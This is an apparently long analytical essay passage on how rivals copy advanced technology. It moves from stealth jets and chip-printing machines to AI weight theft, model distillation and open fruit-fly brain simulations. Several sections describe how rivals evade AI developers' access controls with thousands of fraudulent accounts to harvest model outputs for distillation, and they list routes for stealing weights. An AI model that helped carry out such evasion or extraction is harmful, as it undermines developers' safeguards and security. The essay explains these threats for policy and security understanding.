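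Stealth aircraft were slow to copy partly because small errors matter. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Small errors in the software can do just as much harm, and the F-35, a newer American fighter, has 5.6 million lines of code. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruited one of them would get only a fraction of what the group knew.

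Even the original maker can lose this kind of knowledge. When the United States needed more of a warhead material code-named Fogbank, few records of the process survived, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

Gilli and Gilli put too much weight on complexity. They write that combat aircraft had tens of thousands of components in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s, but the B-29 already had about 105,000 parts when Soviet engineers copied it in under two years. Precision and materials seem to matter more than the number of parts. One of their examples also shows how a rival can get around a lack of skill. Soviet spies obtained information about the quiet propellers on American submarines, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought suitable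 tools from Japanese and Norwegian companies, in breach of Western export controls.

Robert Farley, a specialist in military affairs, objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis answered that being second may be worth little when a slightly better radar can find a slightly worse aircraft. They also thought it remarkable that stealth had spread so slowly, even though a Soviet physicist published the underlying theory in 1962 and Russian and Chinese experts examined the wreck of an American stealth aircraft that Serbia shot down in 1999.

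In an interview, Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli said that experience takes time to gain, whatever a government wants. He was responding to the objection by others that a state with enough political will can build anything. He gave the example of jet engines. Since the 1980s, China had worked on the type used in fighters, and it had spent more than $20 billion in a decade, yet its best engines still exploded in ground tests and its engineers did not know why.

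Experts also disagree about how much the hacking achieved. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* argues that China used data stolen from Lockheed Martin, the maker of the F-22, in the J-20. It cites the correspondence of a man named Su, who pleaded guilty in an American hacking case, and changes to the design, but notes that Pentagon and aviation experts still debate the point. It adds that a fighter can benefit from stolen details without being a copy. This is a fair criticism of tests that only compare the J-20 with the F-22, because the more relevant comparison is with the J-20 that China would have built unaided.

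By 2026 the engine example looked much weaker. In January the J-20's manufacturer released pictures of one flying with what appeared to be the WS-15, the Chinese engine its designers had always wanted, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* reports that the aircraft is now entering service with this engine, which is more powerful on paper than the F-22's but has yet to prove reliable. The Pentagon was more reserved about Chinese engines in general, predicting in its latest annual report that progress would "likely be gradual", as quoted in *Pentagon assessment details Chinese advances in sixth-generation fighters* (2025).

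China has also moved on to designs that do not copy any American fighter in service. Air Data News reports that two tailless stealth aircraft, the J-36 and J-50, have been in testing since December 2024, and that the Pentagon expects fighters of this generation to enter Chinese service by 2035.

The Gillis were therefore right that copying would be slow, but less right about how long the gap would last. Despite the theft, China put an engine comparable to the F-22's into service about 21 years after the United States did. But a lead that comes from experience shrinks as the rival gains experience, and China kept paying for engines that failed until it had one that worked.

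Even with an equivalent aircraft, China may not get equivalent results. Chinese planners overrate the technology itself, according to a June 2026 United States Air Force analysis described in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026). The analysis attributes the success of American stealth aircraft to commanders using them as one part of a larger air campaign. The Air Force, as a rival, has an interest in this conclusion, but new technology often does need new ways of working. A thief with a million emulated workers would likewise have to decide what to do with them.

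### The machine that prints the smallest chips

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of machines that print chips with extreme-ultraviolet light. In each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. The tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Exceptionally smooth mirrors, made by the German company Zeiss, direct this light onto the chip. ASML has never been allowed to sell one of these machines to China.

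In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine early that year. According to its unnamed sources, the team included former ASML engineers and built the machine by reverse engineering, using some parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. One recruit received an identity card with a false name and then recognised former colleagues who were also using false names. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor. It produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

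This is a limited breakthrough, because a working prototype can still be many years from making commercial chips. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its machines appeared in 2019. Most of those 18 years went into making the light brighter, the mirrors better and the whole machine reliable enough to run all day. Mirrors of Zeiss's quality were reportedly among the main things the Chinese team lacked.

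But going from prototype to chips in three to five years, by 2028 or 2030, would still be remarkably fast. ASML's monopoly on useful machines would then have lasted about a decade. If the team meets either date, the former employees will probably deserve much of the credit, since they already know which approaches ASML tried and abandoned. Governments can use export controls to keep a machine out of a country much more easily than they can stop a retired engineer from going there.

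Tacit knowledge is therefore difficult to steal through documents, but a rival can get it fairly easily by hiring people who have it. Khan brought some to Pakistan, and the Soviet engineers who trained at Rolls-Royce in 1947 took some home. Tacit knowledge holds rivals back most when they need hundreds of people with different skills and those people have good reasons to stay where they are.

### Know-how in an emulation project

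Making new emulations would probably depend on tacit knowledge about as much as making jet engines or chip-printing machines does. An error in preparing or imaging the brain might not show until the emulation behaved strangely. A rival with stolen protocols but no experienced staff could spend years looking for the cause, as Chinese engineers did with their exploding engines. A delay of five to ten years would fit the cases of centrifuges and chip-printing machines. The delay would be shorter for a rival that hired the right people or had long been scanning animal brains.

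A finished emulation needs much less of this, since a thief with compatible computers has nothing left to manufacture. Running one could still take some experience. Gilli and Gilli point out that software depends on fitting its hardware exactly, which would matter if the first project had used special chips. The original staff would also know things they had never written down, such as how quickly to start an emulation, what simulated senses it needs to stay calm, or which small fault to ignore. A thief could learn much of this by trial and error, because a failed attempt would use some computer time and the thief could begin again from the saved file, whereas a jet engine that explodes can't be restarted. Such experiments raise ethical problems, which a thief might ignore.

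Emulation also makes tacit knowledge a weaker protection against theft. The American defence official Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line Gilli and Gilli quote with approval. An accurate brain scan would record this kind of knowledge. An engineer who recognises a bad design without knowing why could not put that judgement in a manual, but a working emulation of the engineer would have it. Whoever stole the emulation would acquire the skill without needing to understand it.

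How much a stolen emulation helped the thief would depend on whose it was. An accountant's emulation would know nothing about preparing brain tissue, but a copy of the first project's chief scanning engineer could tell the thief which microscopes to buy, train the technicians and recognise a bad slice. It would know everything the engineer knew when scanned, and whatever the emulation had learned before the theft. Khan took about three and a half years of experience in a Dutch laboratory to Pakistan. This emulation might take a whole career's worth, and the thief could put a hundred copies of it to work on different problems. But it would have to be willing to help, or the thief would have to find a way to force it.

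One engineer would still know only part of the process, like one of the 6,000 people who worked on the F-35. Shulman's proposal to staff the project with copies of a few trusted people would reduce the number of personalities that might turn disloyal, but each person's copies would have to cover more of the work, so each file would contain more of the project's know-how. A thief who took five such files might have nearly all of it. Leaks would be more frequent in a project with thousands of ordinary human employees, but each would reveal less.

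Even a thief with all five would have to build the scanning plant. Emulated experts could prevent many mistakes, but they could not speed up the delivery of microscopes from the factory, and much of the cutting and handling needs skilled people or robots. The time needed to acquire tacit knowledge might shrink from years to months, while the time needed to build and equip the plant stayed almost as long as before.

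The first project could reduce the risk by keeping its emulated engineers on separate computers from the emulations that earn money, and by never using them for outside work. It would be strongly tempted to keep saved copies of these engineers, since they would never retire and the project would not lose their know-how, as the United States lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. But the saved copies would be the project's most valuable files, because a thief who could run them would learn how to make more emulations as well as how to use the stolen ones.

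## Theft, leaks and imitation of AI models

A trained AI model is more like a brain emulation than anything else companies now try to keep secret. Its abilities come from its weights, the numbers it learned during training. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips and months of skilled work, but the finished weights are an ordinary file. Anyone with it and enough computers can run the model without understanding how it works.

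Most leading developers offer "closed" models, keeping the weights private and selling access over the internet. The weights of an "open-weight" model can be downloaded by anyone. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how much it matters to have enough computers. Three days after unveiling it in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its machines, as Krywko reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights a week later, so that companies with their own machines could run K3 themselves.

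K3 is very large for an AI model but tiny compared with an emulation. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one or two bytes each, the weights would take up 2.8 to 5.6 terabytes and fit in the memory of 10 to 20 leading AI chips. A level-4 emulation would need about 28,000 of the same chips. Many small companies could therefore run a stolen model of K3's size, but few organisations could run a stolen emulation.

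### The LLaMA leak of 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gives their sizes as 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta offered researchers the full weights so that they could help evaluate the models. According to CyberScoop, Meta approved the researchers case by case.

The arrangement lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, according to *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* in Computing. The link used BitTorrent, which has downloaders pass pieces of the file to each other, so Meta could not stop the copying by shutting down one website. Instructions for downloading the weights soon appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code, and one user proposed adding the link to Meta's own page there. Some 4chan users said they were already running LLaMA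 at home.

At two bytes per parameter, the whole family comes to about 236 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Computing called it the first time that a major technology company's confidential AI model had leaked to the public. "Confidential" overstates how closely Meta held the files, because it had already given them to people outside the company and had no control over what they did next. The leak is therefore poor evidence of how hard it is to steal weights from a company that guards them. It does show how quickly a leak becomes irreversible, since within days there were too many copies for anyone to recall.

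A smaller leak followed in January 2024, when weights from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, confirmed that they came from an old model and that an employee of an early customer had released them. Both leaks involved files that the developer had voluntarily shared. An emulation owner that installed copies on customers' premises would take the same risk with a much more valuable file.

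### A Google engineer's conviction

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Ding took more than 2,000 pages from Google's systems between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service.

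The documents described Google's AI chip technology, and Ding wanted them for a startup in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were turning Google's workplace rules into criminal law, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports. The jury rejected these arguments after deliberating for three hours.

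Ding copied documents for almost a year and stayed at Google for about eight months after that, so the company's defences against insider theft were apparently slow to work. The documents he took, about chips and data centres, help a rival build the hardware for training models but, unlike the LLaMA leak, contain no trained model. The equivalent in an emulation project would be an engineer taking the plans for the scanning plant or the special-purpose computers.

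Know-how of this kind is harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that it has no single location. Some of it is in source code and experimental systems, some in messages between colleagues, and some only in people's heads. An employee can give away part of it in a short conversation, and a visitor can learn something by glancing at a screen. An emulation project would have the same problem with its scanning methods and its knowledge of how much biological detail to include. It could lock the emulation file in one building, but its engineers would still take what they knew with them when they left.

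### What it would take to stop a state

The standard study of how to protect weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 for RAND, an American research organisation. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribery, planting staff, compromising suppliers and breaking in by force, and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one. It also defines five security levels, one for each class of attacker.

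| Security level | Attacker that it should usually stop | Rough limit of that attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, one year, $10 million |
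| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The lower levels mostly require a company to apply ordinary good security practice consistently. At higher levels it has to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people access them, check its suppliers and plan for the possibility that some employees are working for someone else. At the top level, SL5, the weights sit on a network with almost no connection to the outside. Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would take years of further work and probably help from government security agencies.

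Developers started a long way from that. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops. The speaker expected companies to move them entirely into data centres. In May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a standard for data centres at the top security level. They describe even this level only as security that "could plausibly thwart" a capable state's highest-priority operations. Two years after the RAND study, specialists were still working out what SL5 should contain.

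On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. This was an unusually clear sign that Anthropic thought its own protection needed improving. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

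Anthropic was thus admitting that its security was below the standard it wanted for the next generation of models. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the passage, and one reader commented that Anthropic might be using the time for later stages of training on models it had already started. If so, the delay slowed the company less than it seemed to.

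Other developers may be less willing to wait. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that market forces alone will not produce enough security, although AI companies have strong reasons to protect their property. A company that loses its weights bears only part of the damage, since a thief may use them against other people. Strict security also slows the company's own researchers every day. The owner of an emulation would face a similar choice, and would be most tempted to skimp on security when it thought a rival was close.

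A state that stole a closed model's weights would have good reason to hide the theft, as the Soviet Union hid its access to Bletchley Park's decrypts. The public record of thefts therefore over-represents careless thieves and leakers who wanted everyone to have the weights.

### How distillation works

A rival can also learn from a model without getting near its weights. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student acquires similar abilities. It usually works like this:

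1. The student's developer collects a large set of questions covering the abilities it wants, such as writing computer programs.
2. It puts these questions to the teacher and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It discards answers that are wrong or repetitive.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers.
5. It tests the student, finds its weak points and collects more questions about those.

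The fourth step has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the teacher answers a question x with a series of words y₁, y₂, and so on up to yₙ. (In practice these are "tokens", which are words or parts of words.) The student assigns a probability p to each possible next word. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the loss

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

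The loss falls as the student gives higher probabilities to the words the teacher chose. After enough examples, the student tends to answer similar questions as the teacher would. A developer that owns the teacher can train the student better by using the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word, whereas a customer normally sees only the finished text.

Distillation can be very cheap. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models, for less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model in the researchers' own small comparison. The Stanford group had Meta's permission to use LLaMA, but the leak of LLaMA gave hobbyists the same starting point.

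Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges this practice as legitimate, but objects to competitors distilling Anthropic's models against its terms of use. Those competitors are reverse engineering a model from its behaviour. They never see its weights or learn how it was trained, but they may no longer need to once they have distilled it.

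### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI first accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed almost as well as the best American ones. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek's employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

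Anthropic published more detailed figures the same month. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades to reward a student model for its own good answers, so the student isn't limited to copying the teacher. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If this account is right, rivals can start learning from a product within a day of its release.

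American officials had long attributed China's rapid progress in AI to distillation. In July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale and called this theft of American technology. Shen reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) that several AI experts called the charge political or reckless. They said that the officials had offered no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

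Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. The timing is a good argument against the view that K3 is only a copy of Fable, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that Moonshot added data from Fable near the end of training, which could take days or weeks. Anthropic had also offered Fable to the public for a few days in June, before the government made it withdraw the model until July.

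In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. They also dispute DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

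The advisory gives outsiders little reason to accept its strongest claim. It lists models and topics but does not estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the distilled data. Some of its dates are also odd. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so they can have contributed only to later versions of R1 and V3.

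China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's own efforts for its progress, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the companies did not immediately respond to questions. The commerce ministry mostly defended the practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson said that distillation is a common and neutral technique, that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that China would retaliate if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

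Chinese developers probably collected American models' outputs on a large scale. Anthropic can see its own traffic and says it traced some accounts to named researchers. But no court has tested these accusations, as one did the case against Ding. The benefit to the Chinese models is much less certain, and some of the researchers who defended Moonshot pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

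The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a developer can be the only one with a given level of ability. The usual way to measure it is to take an open-weight model's score on a test and find when a closed model first reached it. If a closed model first scored 60 in March and an open-weight model first did in July, the lag is four months.

The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), applies this method to models from 2024 onwards. The research group Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version limited to computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis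 finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate for computer security.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry | October | Computer security | 6–7 months |
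| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Semafor | August | Computer security | 4–7 months |

Amodei gave a slightly longer estimate, writing that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. The shortest figures come from general scores, which many developers work hard to improve, and open-weight models do worse on more specialised tests. All these comparisons leave out models that the leading companies have trained but not released, so the true lead is probably longer than the table shows.

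Even so, most of these lags are shorter than the year that Hanson expected for emulation. They fit his picture of many groups working on similar designs and learning from one another. Short lags also mean that security delays take up a larger share of a developer's lead. If a developer is 93 days ahead, a six-week delay to protect its weights uses up almost half its lead.

The lag combines the effects of theft and distillation with those of other ways to catch up. An open-weight developer may have read published research, hired a competitor's engineers, distilled a closed model and had good ideas of its own. The difference between the best Chinese model's lag (93 days) and the best American model's (177 days) is not a reliable measure of the benefit of illicit distillation, because Amazon may have put less effort into its open-weight model than Moonshot did, and American companies may distil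 closed models too.

Changes over time are also inconclusive. One reader of StanislavKrym's post thought that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation much harder. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) does say that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Raschka's December figure is lower than Epoch's four months, but the two use different measures, so the lower figure may not mean that the gap has narrowed again. The same reader suggested that companies which can no longer distil a model would have more reason to steal its weights. An emulation owner that refused to sell any services might encourage theft for the same reason.

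Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, argued that China "can never get ahead" in AI because its companies distil American models, according to ABC News. This would be true of a company that only distilled, since it would have to wait for each new American model. A company that also does its own research can catch up cheaply through distillation and spend the savings on developing something new. Klimov did much the same with the Nene jet engine, which he first copied and then improved.

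### Guarded weights and a guarded emulation

An emulation would be harder to steal than an AI model. A level-4 emulation is about 1,400 to 2,900 times the size of Kimi K3, so a simple limit on how much data can leave the building would protect it far better. If the owner's equipment let out no more than one terabyte a day, a thief could send out a model like K3 in less than a week, but the emulation would take 22 years. An insider also could not carry the emulation out in a pocket, as someone could have done with LLaMA. Staff would be much more likely to leak the project's methods than the emulation itself.

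An emulation might also need to run in fewer places. A popular model runs in many data centres, some belonging to other companies, and each is another target. An early emulation would fill a large part of one data centre and have few customers, so its owner could keep it at a single guarded site, although this advantage would shrink as the business grew.

The limit on traffic would do almost nothing to prevent distillation, because text is compact. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint contained 4 kilobytes, or roughly 700 words, they would total 64 gigabytes, which could leave the building in under two hours. The owner cannot block text like this without also blocking the work its customers pay for.

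But 64 gigabytes is only about 1/125,000 of a level-4 emulation, so a rival could not use it to reconstruct the brain. At best, the rival would get what Sandberg and Bostrom call a simulation, because distillation trains a student model only to match outputs, and only for the kinds of question asked. Two models with very different internal workings could give the same answers to all 16 million questions and different answers to the next one.

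The resulting imitation would not help a rival much in making emulations, but it could still cost the monopolist much of its income. Many customers want a correct tax return and do not care whether a particular accountant's mind produced it. A rival that trained a capable AI model on a few million of the emulation's answers might sell something almost as good for much less.

Jobs that depend on long relationships, confidential knowledge or judgement in rare emergencies would be harder to imitate, because a record of past answers covers them poorly. The most profitable early uses of emulations might therefore be those with no such record. An owner worried about imitation could concentrate on these uses, but would have to turn away a lot of routine work.

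Distillers would also get less from each of an emulation's answers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, because a student model learns more from the full reasoning than from the conclusion alone. Some AI models write out much of their reasoning. An emulated engineer would think privately and hand over only the finished design, unless the customer asked for an explanation.

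The owner of an emulation could also check its customers more carefully. Twenty-four thousand false accounts are easy to miss among the users of a mass-market product, but a company with fifty wealthy clients could meet all of them. The emulation itself might notice strange questions from a client, though this would be less likely if the owner followed Shulman's suggestion and regularly replaced working copies with fresh ones from a saved state. Each copy would see only a few conversations and find nothing odd in them, so the owner would have to look for patterns centrally, as AI companies do now.

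Shulman thought that selling an emulation's services remotely would keep its software extremely safe from theft. AI companies have since sold access to their models this way on a large scale. Customers never receive the model file, so this avoids the kind of leak that Meta and Mistral had. But it has not stopped competitors from learning from the models' outputs, and Anthropic's delay suggests that at least one leading developer did not think its files were safe enough.

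The attackers might also be stronger than RAND assumed. RAND's top class of attacker has up to $1 billion to spend on one operation. If exclusive rights to a cheap emulation were worth trillions, as Hanson estimated, a state could reasonably spend many times that. Nevo's list of threats to AI companies already includes armed break-ins and military takeover, and a private company can do very little against either. The first emulation project would probably have to ask its own government for protection, and that government might take the emulations for itself.

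## Open fruit-fly brain maps and the case for open emulation research

AI developers guard their models' weights because they can sell access to them. Emulation researchers have nothing comparable to sell yet, and they give most of their results away. Anyone can download a wiring map of a whole fruit-fly brain and simulate it at home. The first emulation project and its rivals would all start from this public material, which limits how far ahead the first could get.

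### The FlyWire map

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents FlyWire, the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain. FlyWire covers 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in the brain of one female.

Several groups shared the work. One team had already sliced and imaged the brain and put the pictures in the public domain. A group at Princeton realigned the images, traced the neurons with software and built an online system where people could correct the software's mistakes. At first, fly laboratories around the world corrected the neurons they wanted to study. Teams at Princeton and Cambridge later did most of the rest, with help from volunteers. The author list includes staff of a company in the Philippines and someone at a high school in Taiwan.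 The correcting took 33 person-years for the first version, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

Anyone can download the map or browse it on a website called Codex. The map includes labels for more than 8,400 types of cell and predictions of which chemical each neuron uses to signal. At the 8 bytes per connection that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for a human brain, the fly's synapses would take up about 440 megabytes, less than many films.

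One fly's brain map is also a good guide to other flies' brains. The FlyWire map largely agrees with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain on the strong connections and the number of cells of each type. Mineault points out that a fly's behaviour depends mostly on its wiring, whereas learning shapes much more of what a mammal's cortex does. A published map of one person's brain would therefore be a poorer guide to anyone else's.

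### What the wiring could predict

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a running simulation of about 127,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, which slowly leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When neuron j fires, it changes the voltage of neuron i in proportion to

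W × A_ij,

where A_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if j inhibits its targets. W is the strength of a single synapse. It is the same everywhere and was the only number that the researchers had to adjust. They took all the others from the map or from earlier studies.

The team switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar and watched a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. The motor neuron fired every time. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's real wiring.

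A harder test used living flies, modified so that light would switch on one chosen type of neuron. Of 106 types in the feeding region, the simulation predicted that 11 would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always predicting no response would have been right 87% of the time, because only 14 types triggered one. Finding 10 of those 14 with one false positive is better evidence for the simulation than its overall accuracy.

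The model's errors mostly come from what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so a neuron that works by quieting others often has nothing to quiet. The model also lacks neuromodulation, the slower chemical signals that change how neurons respond. It failed to predict the importance of one cell type, called Usnea, and a follow-up experiment suggested that Usnea works through such signals. The model also doesn't simulate learning or hunger.

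### The virtual fly of March 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. According to the launch text, reposted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, the earlier brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure appears to come from the proboscis test, which covered one movement.

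According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon combined parts that other researchers had published: Shiu's brain model, a model of the fly's visual system, and a virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turned events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updated the brain model, and converted the activity of a few output neurons into commands such as "turn" or "walk forward". A real fly has more than a thousand neurons carrying commands from brain to body.

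The company was fairly frank about the limits. It said that it had set the links between brain and body by hand, that the visual signals were "decorative" because they hardly affected what the fly did, and that separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* focuses on those controllers. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues that the body could already walk and groom, so the brain model only had to switch these routines on. Even random signals might then produce behaviour that looks like a fly's. The foundation wants companies that announce an upload to release their code and data so that others can check the claim.

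Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tested a related worry by connecting a simulated worm's brain to a virtual fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, after training, the worm's brain could make the fly walk. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said nobody could tell whether Eon's fly was more accurate than a random network, because Eon had not published exactly how it built the fly. Shiu largely accepted the criticism and suggested calling Eon's fly a digital twin or an embodied model.

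Brunton's experiment may apply less directly to Eon than the article suggests. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to join the parts, but Eon says it chose the links by hand. If Eon's account is correct, training did not make an unsuitable brain work. However, the foundation's objection would then be stronger, because so much of the behaviour came from the body.

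The secrecy didn't protect much. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes an attempt by a blogger who is not a neuroscientist to rebuild the demonstration from published data and what little Eon had explained. The blogger had hoped that the taste of sugar made the fly walk towards food, but learned that it did not.

### From publication to Minecraft in two days

A newer map shows how quickly people can use open data. In *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (2026), Januszewski and Jain announced on 3 September 2026 a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made by the Janelia research campus, Google and partners. The nerve cord works roughly like a spinal cord, so a simulation can now follow signals from the brain towards the muscles. The project took ten years and 44 person-years of checking, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese technology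 report. Two days after publication, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra, had the simulated nervous system steering a fly in the game Minecraft.

Other hobbyists connected it to Doom and Super Mario 64, as Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), dated nine days after the announcement, describes a home-built machine with mechanical legs and a webcam for eyes. Its simulated brain has all 166,700 neurons and uses Shiu's parameters. On one consumer graphics card, it runs about 1.5 times as fast as a real fly's brain.

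The two-day figure understates the copying delay, though, because enthusiasts could have begun earlier. Zanichelli and colleagues already cited an account of the male map in 2025. Most of what the enthusiasts made also did less than it appeared to. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a simulated fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its maker had trained it on a single song and it hardly used visual input. The hobbyists quickly copied the map and the simulation, but no working emulation of a fly existed for them to copy.

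### What nobody knows yet

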